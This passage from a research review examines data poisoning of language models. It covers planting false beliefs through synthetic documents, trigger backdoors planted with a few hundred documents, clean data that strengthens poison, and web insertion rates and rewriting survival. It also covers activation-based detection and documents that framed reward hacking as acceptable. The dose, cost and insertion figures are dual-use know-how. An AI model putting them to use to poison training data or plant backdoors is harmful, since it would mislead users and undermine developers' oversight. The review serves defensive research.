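| Dwarf planet, 3B | 0.94 to 0.99 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| Dwarf planet, 8B | 0.85 to 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics, 3B | 0.68 to 0.89 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 0.40 to 0.94 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

Belief in every planted claim rose. In the smaller model, belief in related statements shifted too, but in the larger one this happened only for the claim about mathematics. The smaller model also changed its ratings of unrelated statements more, so part of the apparent spread may have been general disturbance. If larger models do keep a false claim more isolated, a poisoner would find it harder to make them reason from it. But two small models are weak evidence of a trend, and Slocum and colleagues found that planted beliefs were as strong or stronger in larger models.

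The experiment also provides weak evidence against the idea that strong prior beliefs resist change. Neighbouring statements with initial probe readings near 0 or 1 moved more than those near the middle, generally towards the middle. But these statements were mostly guesses about consequences, not facts repeated thousands of times in the model's training data. A probe reading near 0 also may not indicate firm knowledge, since the same probe gave the non-existent dwarf planet a reading of 0.94 in the smaller model before any training. Slocum and colleagues' results are better evidence about resistance because they are based on models' answers as well as on probes.

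Planting a falsehood may also weaken a model's distinction between true and false statements on other subjects. In the 8B model, the average gap between true and false simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China", shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on a planted falsehood. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematical reasoning reduced it to 0.75, so the falsehoods did not necessarily cause the drop.

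Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a related side effect. They trained versions of Qwen3 8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false claim. These models were worse than the original at judging whether things were real or fictional. Their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the damage.

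### Repeating without believing

Critics of the method doubt that the models believe anything new. One compared them to party members in Soviet Russia, who learned what *Pravda* printed and repeated it on the right occasions. Another showed that the original four tests can't rule out that the models repeat claims without believing them. An unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, instructed to pretend that a false claim about honey was true, scored 100% on all four tests, and close to 100% even when it was also prompted to doubt what it had learned.

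Slocum and colleagues got a different result when they prompted their model to pretend to believe the claims. It did well on direct questions but poorly once they told it to scrutinise its reasoning. The wording of the prompts and the choice of claims may explain the difference. Either way, a high score on direct questions isn't enough to distinguish belief from role-play.

A training experiment better answers the objection that the model is only playing a role. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that opened with an instruction to pretend a false claim was true. When they tested it without the instruction, the model no longer treated the claim as true. Models trained on ordinary synthetic documents still treat the claim as true without any such instruction, so the documents must teach more than a role.

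One researcher proposed a tougher test, which is to plant 100 false facts, train the model to tell true from false on 50 of them, and see whether it can then do so for the other 50. The strict probes apply a similar idea to the model's internal activity. The most plausible claims pass these probes and most of the others fail, although a claim might fail because the probe detected a quirk of the documents rather than disbelief.

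Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested depth by training the model further. Their claim concerned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, which presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of it, even in debates and under hostile prompts. (Documents of this kind can also change how often a model does it, as Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, reported.)

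Next, the researchers used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reward hack. Models that learn to do this often also start to misbehave in unrelated ways, apparently because they associate reward hacking with bad conduct. Telling the model in its prompt that reward hacking was acceptable prevented this wider misbehaviour, but training it on the documents did not. Models trained on the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment after learning to reward hack, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on them.

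But when the documents linked reward hacking to particular ethical views that the model had no reason to associate with it, those views did appear after the same kind of training. Documents could therefore create a new association but not override an old one, much as a claim about an unfamiliar subject is easier to plant than one that contradicts what the model firmly knows. The comparison is loose because whether reward hacking is acceptable is a value judgement, not a fact.

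For many attackers, it would matter little whether a model believes a false claim or only repeats it, because a user who asks one question and accepts the answer is misled either way. The difference matters more when users dispute the claim, when the model has to work out its consequences, or when a developer trains the model further.

### How many documents, and how much other text

Slocum and colleagues trained models on sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. At 10,000 documents, belief in the subtle errors and recent events was high when measured by direct questions. The 40,000 documents came to about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with a cheaper model, so money is evidently not the main obstacle to planting a claim this way.

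These amounts are 10 to 50 times the 100,000 tokens estimated earlier for teaching a model one new fact in pretraining. The comparison is rough, since the documents describe a whole story and the tests measure more than recall. Fewer distinct documents can also be enough if training repeats them, at least for plausible claims. Still, none of these results suggest that a few hundred documents, each used once, would reliably plant a false claim.

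The planted documents' share of the training data is a bigger difference from real poisoning. Slocum and colleagues mixed in an equal number of web texts, which hardly weakened belief, but half of the set was still planted. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) added up to two ordinary texts for every synthetic one. A small Qwen model and a small Gemma model lost a little of the planted belief, and a Llama model with 1 billion weights lost considerably more.

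Even in the most diluted mixture, one document in three supported the claim. The same 20 million tokens would be about one part in 750,000 of a 15-trillion-token pretraining corpus.

### Traces inside the model

Minder and colleagues found that concentrated training leaves marks that a developer can read without knowing what to look for. They ran 10,000 random web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens. For each position they averaged the difference:

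δ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

When the researchers translated δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 were relevant to the fine-tuning data, even though the web texts had nothing to do with the planted claim. For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "culinary". Adding a scaled-up δ to the model's activations as it wrote made its text begin to resemble its training documents.

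They then gave this information to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. Twenty of these had trained on synthetic documents about false facts, and the rest on other narrow material. The agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases with δ and five questions to the model, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no δ. The agent with δ was less successful at identifying details, reaching the top two grades for only 30% of the models, so a developer might learn that someone had tampered with the baking advice without learning which temperature was wrong.

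The marks seem to come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant bias towards cakes helps the model predict all of them. When the researchers removed the component of the activations along δ, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting the synthetic documents, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

Slocum and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents alone also brought up the planted subject when answering distantly related questions. When asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, the models often named the planted claim, probably because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text does.

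Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes much of this evidence. Adding one ordinary text for every ten synthetic ones reduced the traces substantially, and with equal amounts the agent could no longer reliably identify even the subject. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces chatbots left few or no readable traces.

Comparing activations is therefore most useful against an attacker who fine-tunes a published model on one claim and redistributes the model, provided that the original is available. A few poisoned examples in a large and varied fine-tuning set would probably change the activations too little to detect. If the claim entered during pretraining, the developer would have no clean version of the model to compare.

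## Backdoors planted with 250 documents

The synthetic-document experiments devoted at least a third of the training documents to the planted claim. An attacker who can only add to someone else's data will control a tiny fraction of it. Backdoor researchers have used much smaller amounts of poison and tried to find out whether an attack's success depends on the proportion of poisoned documents or their absolute number. Adding clean data makes an attack harder if the proportion matters, but if the number matters, attackers need to control a smaller share of the data as training sets grow.

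### Early results in percentages

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models of 770 million to 11 billion weights to judge whether texts were favourable or hostile. Their training data covered ten tasks with about 500 examples each. Around 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model with 3 billion weights treat most texts containing a chosen phrase as favourable, even in thirteen tasks it had not been trained on. The attack did not reduce accuracy on ordinary texts, and it also worked with a phrase that was itself an insult.

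The models learned the poison later than the clean data. The attack succeeded on 21.4% of test texts after two epochs and 92.8% after ten, although accuracy on clean data was only 4.5% lower after two epochs than after ten. Late learning therefore occurs with backdoors as well as with unknown facts, which Gekhman and colleagues' model learned later than known ones.

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024), Bowen, Murphy and colleagues compared 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned to obey harmful requests, or to adopt a political slant, more readily than smaller ones. The trend was similar for a backdoor that inserted flaws into code, but it was not statistically significant. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models seemed harder to poison. One possible reason for the general trend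 is that larger models learn more from each example.

Every training set had 5,000 examples, so a rate of 2% always meant 100 poisoned examples, and the experiment could not separate the effect of the rate from that of the count. The difference matters most in pretraining, where even a very low rate can require a huge number of poisoned documents.

### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by holding the number fixed while the clean data grew. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the data for each of these eight combinations,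 and repeated every run three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. To test this, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary texts with and without the trigger. They then compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how unpredictable a text is from one token to the next. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

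Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The threshold must lie between these two counts, in a range the researchers did not test. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made no clear difference to the attack's effect.

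In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more clean data, so they might have offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by learning faster. The extra runs with the smaller models help rule this out as the whole explanation, because a fourfold increase in clean data also made little difference when model size stayed the same.

The poison rate still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining data and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. The results roughly followed

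Δ ≈ *C* ε^*a*

where *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Under this formula, adding clean data reduces the damage from a fixed amount of poison. A backdoor is a much narrower goal, because it has to change the model's response to only one cue.

### Switching from English to German

Souly and colleagues also tested whether poisoning could make a model switch from English to German after a trigger, a behaviour that leaves the output coherent. For this they resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B, an open model, from its halfway point. They varied how many texts in a poisoned batch were poisoned and how often such batches occurred, which gave overall poison rates between 0.1% and 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned texts the model had processed.

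Planting the backdoor took more poisoned texts when they were concentrated in a few batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data, and that extra poisoned texts within one step add less.

This makes it difficult to estimate how many poisoned documents the language switch requires. In an appendix, the researchers took versions of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through and the end, and trained each on batches of only poisoned texts. All three switched language reliably after four batches, regardless of how much clean text they had already processed. At 1,024 texts per batch, that is about 4,100 poisoned texts, far more than 250, but only four gradient steps. The experiment does not show how many documents would be enough if they were scattered throughout pretraining.

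The side effects were small. The poisoned models did not switch language when the trigger was absent. Strings that resembled the trigger sometimes caused the switch, but this became rare again with further clean training. One poisoned model's scores on eight standard tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most one percentage point, so a developer checking for the kind of forgetting that new facts cause would have seen no sign of it.

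### Fine-tuning with up to 100,000 clean examples

In their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a more harmful behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch to obey dangerous requests that contained a trigger and refuse them otherwise. For every poisoned example, the training set also included a dangerous request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. As the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given attack success rate hardly changed. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000, complied with 96% of test requests that contained the trigger and refused all those without it.

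The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service and got the same result for both dangerous requests and switching to German. For German, an appendix reports that the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety poisoned examples are 9% of the smallest set and 0.09% of the largest.

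| Behaviour and setting | Amount of clean data | Poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, pretraining from scratch | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250 worked, 100 failed |
| German, resumed pretraining of Pythia | 35,000 to 142,000 earlier batches | About 4,100, in four gradient steps |
| Dangerous requests, fine-tuning of Llama | About 1,000 examples | 100, for 96% success in one model |
| German, fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90, for over 80% success |

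The researchers also looked for a formula that fits the fine-tuning results. For German on GPT-3.5, with β poisoned examples in a set of *n*, they arrived at

attack success rate ≈ (2/*n*)^(0.9^β)

The number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate, β, then grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of *n*. Raising *n* from 1,000 to 100,000 examples increases β by about five. The formula predicts 80% success with 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed more, so it is a better guide to the trend than to the counts. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes in the data can produce a different equation.

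The learning rate had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In sets of 1,000 examples, a 16-fold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. The developer usually chooses the learning rate, so an outside attacker can't know in advance how many poisoned examples will be enough.

### How far the result reaches

Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the project, limits the finding in its summary to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. More complicated behaviours may require more poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a more complex behaviour in a software agent. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but the agent never learned the behaviour from fewer than 750.

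The largest pretraining run used 260 billion tokens, while recent open models have trained on nearly 60 times as many. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as the clean data grew 20-fold, so it may well stay that way with even more data, but that is an extrapolation.

Backdoors also faded when training continued on clean data. Pythia's language-switching backdoor weakened slowly over at least 1,700 further gradient steps. The speed varied with how the poison had been mixed in, although the backdoor had initially worked almost perfectly in all the models. Backdoors faded more completely in fine-tuning. When all the poison came at the beginning, enough clean data afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. A document seen early in pretraining might therefore have little effect by the end.

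Souly and colleagues used a small substitute for realistic post-training. They trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches a model to respond well to bad requests. Training on at least 100 such examples brought the German backdoor's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test favours the defender, because the training targeted the behaviour that the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does may have no reason to include such examples, and some backdoors in other experiments have survived post-training.

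### Why a behaviour may be cheap

A plausible explanation is that every poisoned example teaches the model the same association, that German should follow the trigger, even though the text before the trigger varies. In Kaplan and colleagues' memory formula, gradient steps that push the same key towards the same answer add up, whereas thousands of separate facts each need their own steps.

The same formula suggests why clean data hardly matters. A training text changes the model's response to a trigger only to the extent that their keys overlap. If ordinary text never contains the trigger, a billion more clean documents will barely change that response. Small overlaps would still gradually weaken the association, which would fit the slow fading under clean training.

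The model may also already be able to produce the response, as in the language switch, where GPT-3.5 itself had generated the German answers in its poisoned examples.

None of this is a measured result. Souly and colleagues counted poisoned examples, but they did not examine what changed inside the models or plant a factual claim in the same models for comparison.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer some theoretical support. They solved a toy classifier exactly and asked how strong a trigger must be, α, when the attacker controls a share π of the data. If the network can't adapt its internal features to the data, the answer is

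α ∝ π^(−1/2)

If it can, it develops a detector for the trigger, and the answer becomes

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

Cutting the poison rate to a hundredth then requires a trigger about 3 times as strong, rather than 10 times. Tests with image classifiers showed the same advantage for networks that learn features. However, the theory doesn't predict that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough, because the trigger still has to get stronger as the poison is diluted. It also doesn't distinguish between a behaviour and a claim.

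Gibberish fits the explanation less well than German does. A pretrained model has learned to avoid random strings of tokens, and each poisoned document contains a different one, so there is no fixed response to connect to the trigger. The model may instead learn to spread its predictions over many tokens whenever the trigger appears. That would still be a single association, but hardly an existing skill. Wan and colleagues compared training on random outputs with training on a fixed response, repeating the trigger phrase. Random outputs lowered scores on other tasks by 20.0 points on average, and the fixed response lowered them by 39.3. But models trained on the fixed response often produced single characters instead of the phrase, so disrupting a model may be easy for reasons unrelated to this explanation.

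Facts can also lack competing text. Ordinary documents contain nothing about the mother tongue of an invented person, so a claim about it should also resist dilution. The gibberish backdoor took 420,000 tokens, about four times the 100,000 estimated earlier for teaching one new fact in pretraining, although it took a quarter as many documents. The comparison is rough because that estimate comes from small models trained only on biographies, but it does not show that behaviours always take less text to teach than facts.

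### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In the experiments so far, clean data either made little difference or, when it came after the poisoned data, weakened the backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found cases in which a model learned a backdoor only because clean data was present.

Their main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output has no visible connection to the trait. The researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. They then fine-tuned the original model on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German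 72% of the time if the prompt contained the name, and never otherwise.

Longer training doesn't explain this. The model still gave no German answers after training on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many gradient steps as the full mixture took. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers.

The effect also occurred without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 answers that gave obsolete names for birds, again with a user's name as the trigger. Only 8.1% of its answers to unrelated questions sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. With 20,000 examples of current bird names, the figure rose to 71.9% when the trigger was present. These rates are probably too high, because another model graded the answers leniently, but the contrast is large. Similarly, the share of images of unpoisoned digits that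 a small image classifier misread because of a trigger rose from 9.8% to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, so either could account for the trait. The network tends to link the trait to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the trait then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone does not go with the trait, which leaves the trigger. The fraction of the trait that appears when the trigger is present is

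*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*_p + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c))

where *n*_p and *n*_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data on exactly the same task. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task or to the trigger. With the illustrative values *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an *L* of 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

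Further tests mostly supported this account. The model never learned to answer in German when the trigger name was missing from the data. General instruction data used in place of the clean number lists had no effect, although some of it helped a little in an experiment on misaligned behaviour. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, and the poisoning began to work at 500.

Dilution can still defeat a small attack. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest German rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. The regression model doesn't predict this decline, which seems to begin when a batch contains fewer than one poisoned example on average. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor still worked with 400,000 clean ones.

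These results are compatible with a backdoor needing a nearly constant number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning sets paired each poisoned request with a similar request and a refusal, so the contrast was present no matter how much other data they added. In pretraining, ordinary text without the trigger may provide the same contrast. Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean examples kept their backdoor tied to its trigger, and that the behaviour appeared in ordinary use when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

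The effect of clean data therefore depends on how closely it resembles the poisoned examples and how many poisoned examples there are, so adding it does not always dilute the poison. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could find nothing, then create a working backdoor by adding the batch to a larger set. Clarke and colleagues studied two small language models and an image classifier, and did not test pretraining, so it is unknown how often this would happen in practice.

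They did not plant factual claims either, but a similar contrast could matter there. If a false answer always appears with one person's name, true answers about other people might help a model associate the false answer with that name instead of giving it as a general guess. Clean data would then confine the planted claim more closely to its target and reduce the errors about other people that might have exposed it.

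## False claims planted in pretraining data

Souly and colleagues planted behaviours in pretraining data, but no factual claims. Zhang and colleagues had already planted both, using the same experimental setup for each. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million tokens, were poisoned. They then turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and preference training on clean data. They trained a separate set of models for each type of attack so that the attacks could not interfere with one another.

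### Four goals at the same poison rate

Three of the goals were backdoors, in which a trigger would make the model produce gibberish, repeat its prompt (which could expose a company's confidential instructions) or comply with a harmful request. The other goal, which had no trigger, was to make the model favor a chosen option in 100 comparisons, half about products and half about facts. The chosen factual answer was always false, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest.

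| Goal | Poison rates tried | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | 0.0001% to 0.1% | Up to 100% of answers at 0.1%; clear effect down to 0.001% |
| Repeating the prompt | 0.1% | Larger models leaked more of the prompt than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Obeying harmful requests | 0.1% | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| Slanted comparisons | 0.1% | Consistent preference for the planted option, for both products and facts |

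The slanted comparisons survived post-training and one of the behaviours did not, so these results do not show that claims are harder to plant than behaviours. The most likely reason for the difference is that the post-training included safe answers to harmful requests, which work directly against that backdoor, and probably very little about printers or mountains. The models may also have been too weak to learn the harmful behaviour properly. They were trained on only 5% of the data usually used for OLMo, the open model whose design they shared, and they often wrote incoherent text when a harmful request contained the trigger.

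Zhang and colleagues tried lower poison rates only for the gibberish attack, so their experiment doesn't provide a threshold for false claims. The gibberish attack still worked with about a million poisoned tokens but had no clear effect with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' threshold for gibberish, between about 170,000 and 420,000 tokens, falls inside this range.

All 100 comparisons seem to have shared the same models, so the 100 million tokens of poison come to about a million per comparison. Each question had 40 training versions, so the models must have processed every version hundreds of times.

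Zhang and colleagues scored the comparisons by probability, which is weaker evidence than a model stating a falsehood. But one sample answer suggests that a poisoned model can also state the falsehood in full sentences. After clean post-training, the largest model was asked whether Texas is larger than California. It answered that Texas is slightly smaller and invented areas for both states to match. This contradicts common knowledge, since Texas is more than one and a half times as large. It is a single example, and the researchers did not measure how often their models wrote such answers.

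### A preference for one of two companies

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) tested slanted comparisons at lower poison rates in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to favour one of two competing companies, such as the carmakers Citroen and Renault. Each run used one pair of companies and 40 short texts favouring one company for various reasons. The researchers wrote 20 further test statements per pair and checked whether the model gave each one a higher probability than the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models preferred the chosen company a little over half the time.

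In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a poison rate of 0.1% raised this preference by 19.0 percentage points, from 52.5% to 71.5%. After supervised fine-tuning on clean conversations and safety data, only 2.6 points of that increase remained. At a poison rate of 0.001%, the increase was 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points after it. Using a hundredth as much poison therefore reduced the initial effect by less than half and only slightly reduced the effect that remained after fine-tuning.

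Even at the lowest rate, 0.001%, the largest model must have processed each of the 40 texts more than 200 times. Graf and colleagues trained their models on about 40 tokens per weight, or 52 billion tokens for the largest, and 0.001% of that is about 520,000 tokens. Each text was about 55 tokens (roughly 40 words) long. At the highest rate, the model must have processed each text more than 20,000 times.

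This arithmetic also helps explain why larger models seemed easier to poison at low rates. At a fixed rate, a larger model gets more poisoned tokens because it trains on more text. The table sorts some of the runs by approximate number of poisoned tokens.

| Poisoned tokens | Model | Poison rate | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | +3.0 points | +1.8 points |
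| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 280,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 52 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before fine-tuning, similar amounts of poison had similar effects, even when the poison rate differed tenfold. A slant therefore seems to depend more on the amount of poison than on its share of the data, as backdoors do. The evidence is weaker than Souly and colleagues' because model size and the amount of clean data always rose together in these runs. A larger model may learn more from each text, which could hide some of the effect of dilution.

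The effect also levelled off at around 20 points. Increasing the poisoned tokens from 5.2 million to 52 million added almost nothing, and even the most heavily poisoned models preferred the chosen company on fewer than three-quarters of the test statements. The models may have had little left to learn from more copies of the same 40 texts. Varied wording helps a model use a fact in new questions, so more distinct texts might have produced a larger effect, but Graf and colleagues did not vary the number of texts.

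Fine-tuning removed more of the slant from larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the slant and the largest about 14%. Larger models may learn more from clean examples as well as from poisoned ones, but the experiment didn't test this. The exact figures for the larger models are not very reliable. With only 20 test statements per pair of companies, a difference of two or three points could be chance, and the 709-million-weight model kept less of the slant at the highest poison rate than at either lower rate.

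The researchers also tried three layouts for the poisoned texts. All three shifted the preference by 17 to 21 points before fine-tuning, but afterward the plainest layout had no measurable effect in the two largest models.

If the trend with size continued, post-training would remove a slant planted in this way from any model of commercial size. Zhang and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because they still found a consistent bias in models of up to 7 billion weights after both fine-tuning and preference training. The two experiments used different post-training data, and Zhang and colleagues' largest model had about a third as much pretraining text for its size. Commercial chatbots also go through much longer post-training than either experiment used.

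Two studies that each used about half a million poisoned tokens allow a rough comparison of gibberish and slants. Souly and colleagues used 420,000 tokens to plant a backdoor that reliably made a 13-billion-weight model produce gibberish. Graf and colleagues' slant used 520,000 tokens and changed about one preference in nine, and most of that change disappeared in fine-tuning. The attacks differed in more than their goals, because the slant also had to work without a trigger and against the content of ordinary web pages about the two companies.

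### How much planted text reaches a corpus

Both experiments put the poison straight into the training data. An attacker on the public web has to get it there, and most of it will be lost on the way. Graf and colleagues estimated the losses for text that an outsider tries to insert into web pages belonging to other people:

P(included) = P(page accepts the text) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

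= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempted insertions would reach a training corpus. Most attempts fail at the start because only 3.4% of the sampled archived pages had a place for such text. Filters then discard pages that break simple rules on length or repetition, are not in English, or score poorly for quality. Filtering out duplicate documents made no difference.

The researchers simulated this on archived pages and local copies of websites, and did not alter any live site. Real sites have protections against automated activity that the simulation left out, so the true figure could be lower. The filters came from one open project, Dolma 3, and other developers may use stricter or looser ones. The researchers also tried to improve the planted texts over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but this did not significantly raise the texts' chance of survival.

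Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl is more than Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Poisoning that many would require an attempt on every page in the archive. More practically, they calculate that at an inclusion rate of 0.13%, inserting the 250 documents that were enough for a backdoor would take about 190,000 attempts.

Even this may be too optimistic for the attacker. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged nearly 1,700 tokens, about 30 times the length of the texts that Graf and colleagues inserted, and nobody has shown that 250 short texts would have the same effect. To match the lowest dose given to the 1.3-billion-weight model, an attacker would need over 9,000 short texts and around 7 million attempts. The slant produced by that dose shrank to about two points in fine-tuning.

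Zhang and colleagues considered a poison rate of 0.1% practical for an attacker. They cited an estimate that 6.5% of Wikipedia was open to malicious editing and noted that Wikipedia supplied 4.3% of OLMo's training data. Multiplying these gives nearly 0.3%. In a corpus where Wikipedia is only 0.067% of the documents, the same calculation gives about 0.004%. The figures are not strictly comparable, because one counts tokens and the other documents, but an attacker using a single well-known source can clearly poison a smaller share of the data as corpora grow.

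Graf and colleagues suggest that developers could reduce the risk further by separating a site's own text from text that outsiders have added, or by flagging text that appears between one crawl and the next. They also warn that languages with little text online may be easier to saturate.

### What survives rewriting

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how this rewriting affects poisoned text. They planted the content for Zhang and colleagues' four goals in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each page, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia.

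| Planted content | Pages tested | Share in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted claim | 300 | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer | 300 | 70.0% |
| Trigger for the harmful answer | 300 | 6.7% |
| Repeated prompt | 310 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish | 257 | 1.2% |

Rewriting kept about two-thirds of the claims and almost none of the gibberish. It also broke the backdoor for harmful requests. The harmful answers usually remained, but without the trigger next to them, the model would not learn to associate the two.

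A false claim written in fluent prose should survive paraphrasing better than the behaviours in these experiments, because a paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning. Those behaviours depend on strings that look out of place, such as random characters, which have no meaning to preserve. Paraphrasing could even make a claim easier to learn, because it would turn identical copies into differently worded ones. No one has yet trained models on the rewritten poison to test this.

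The instruction to the rewriting model included nothing about truth. A developer could ask the model to check claims as well as rephrase them, but the check would depend on the model's own knowledge and would not help with matters of opinion, such as which company makes better cars.

### Medical misinformation

A small rise in false medical statements could do real harm. Alber and colleagues studied this risk in a 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the research, describes a simulated attack on the Pile, a widely used training dataset, using AI-generated medical misinformation.

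In the best-known experiment, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles, which cost US$5 to generate. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers as finding that this led to 4.8% more harmful content. According to Ars Technica's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* (2025), just over 7% of answers were harmful when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned, and just over 10% when 0.01% were.

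The 4.8% could be an increase in percentage points or a relative increase. If it means percentage points, the clean model gave harmful answers a little over 2% of the time, and the poison roughly tripled that share. If it is a relative increase, the clean model's share was already close to 7%, and the poison hardly changed it. In either case, the rise from 7% to 10% with ten times as much poison is modest.

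Human reviewers checked for harmful medical content in general, rather than for one chosen claim. A model can give more harmful answers by repeating any of the falsehoods in 2,000 articles, or by becoming less reliable about vaccines altogether. The overall rate of harmful answers therefore doesn't show how often the model states a particular falsehood when asked, which an attacker who wanted patients to hear that falsehood would need to know. At the lowest poison rate, more than nine in ten answers were still free of harmful content.

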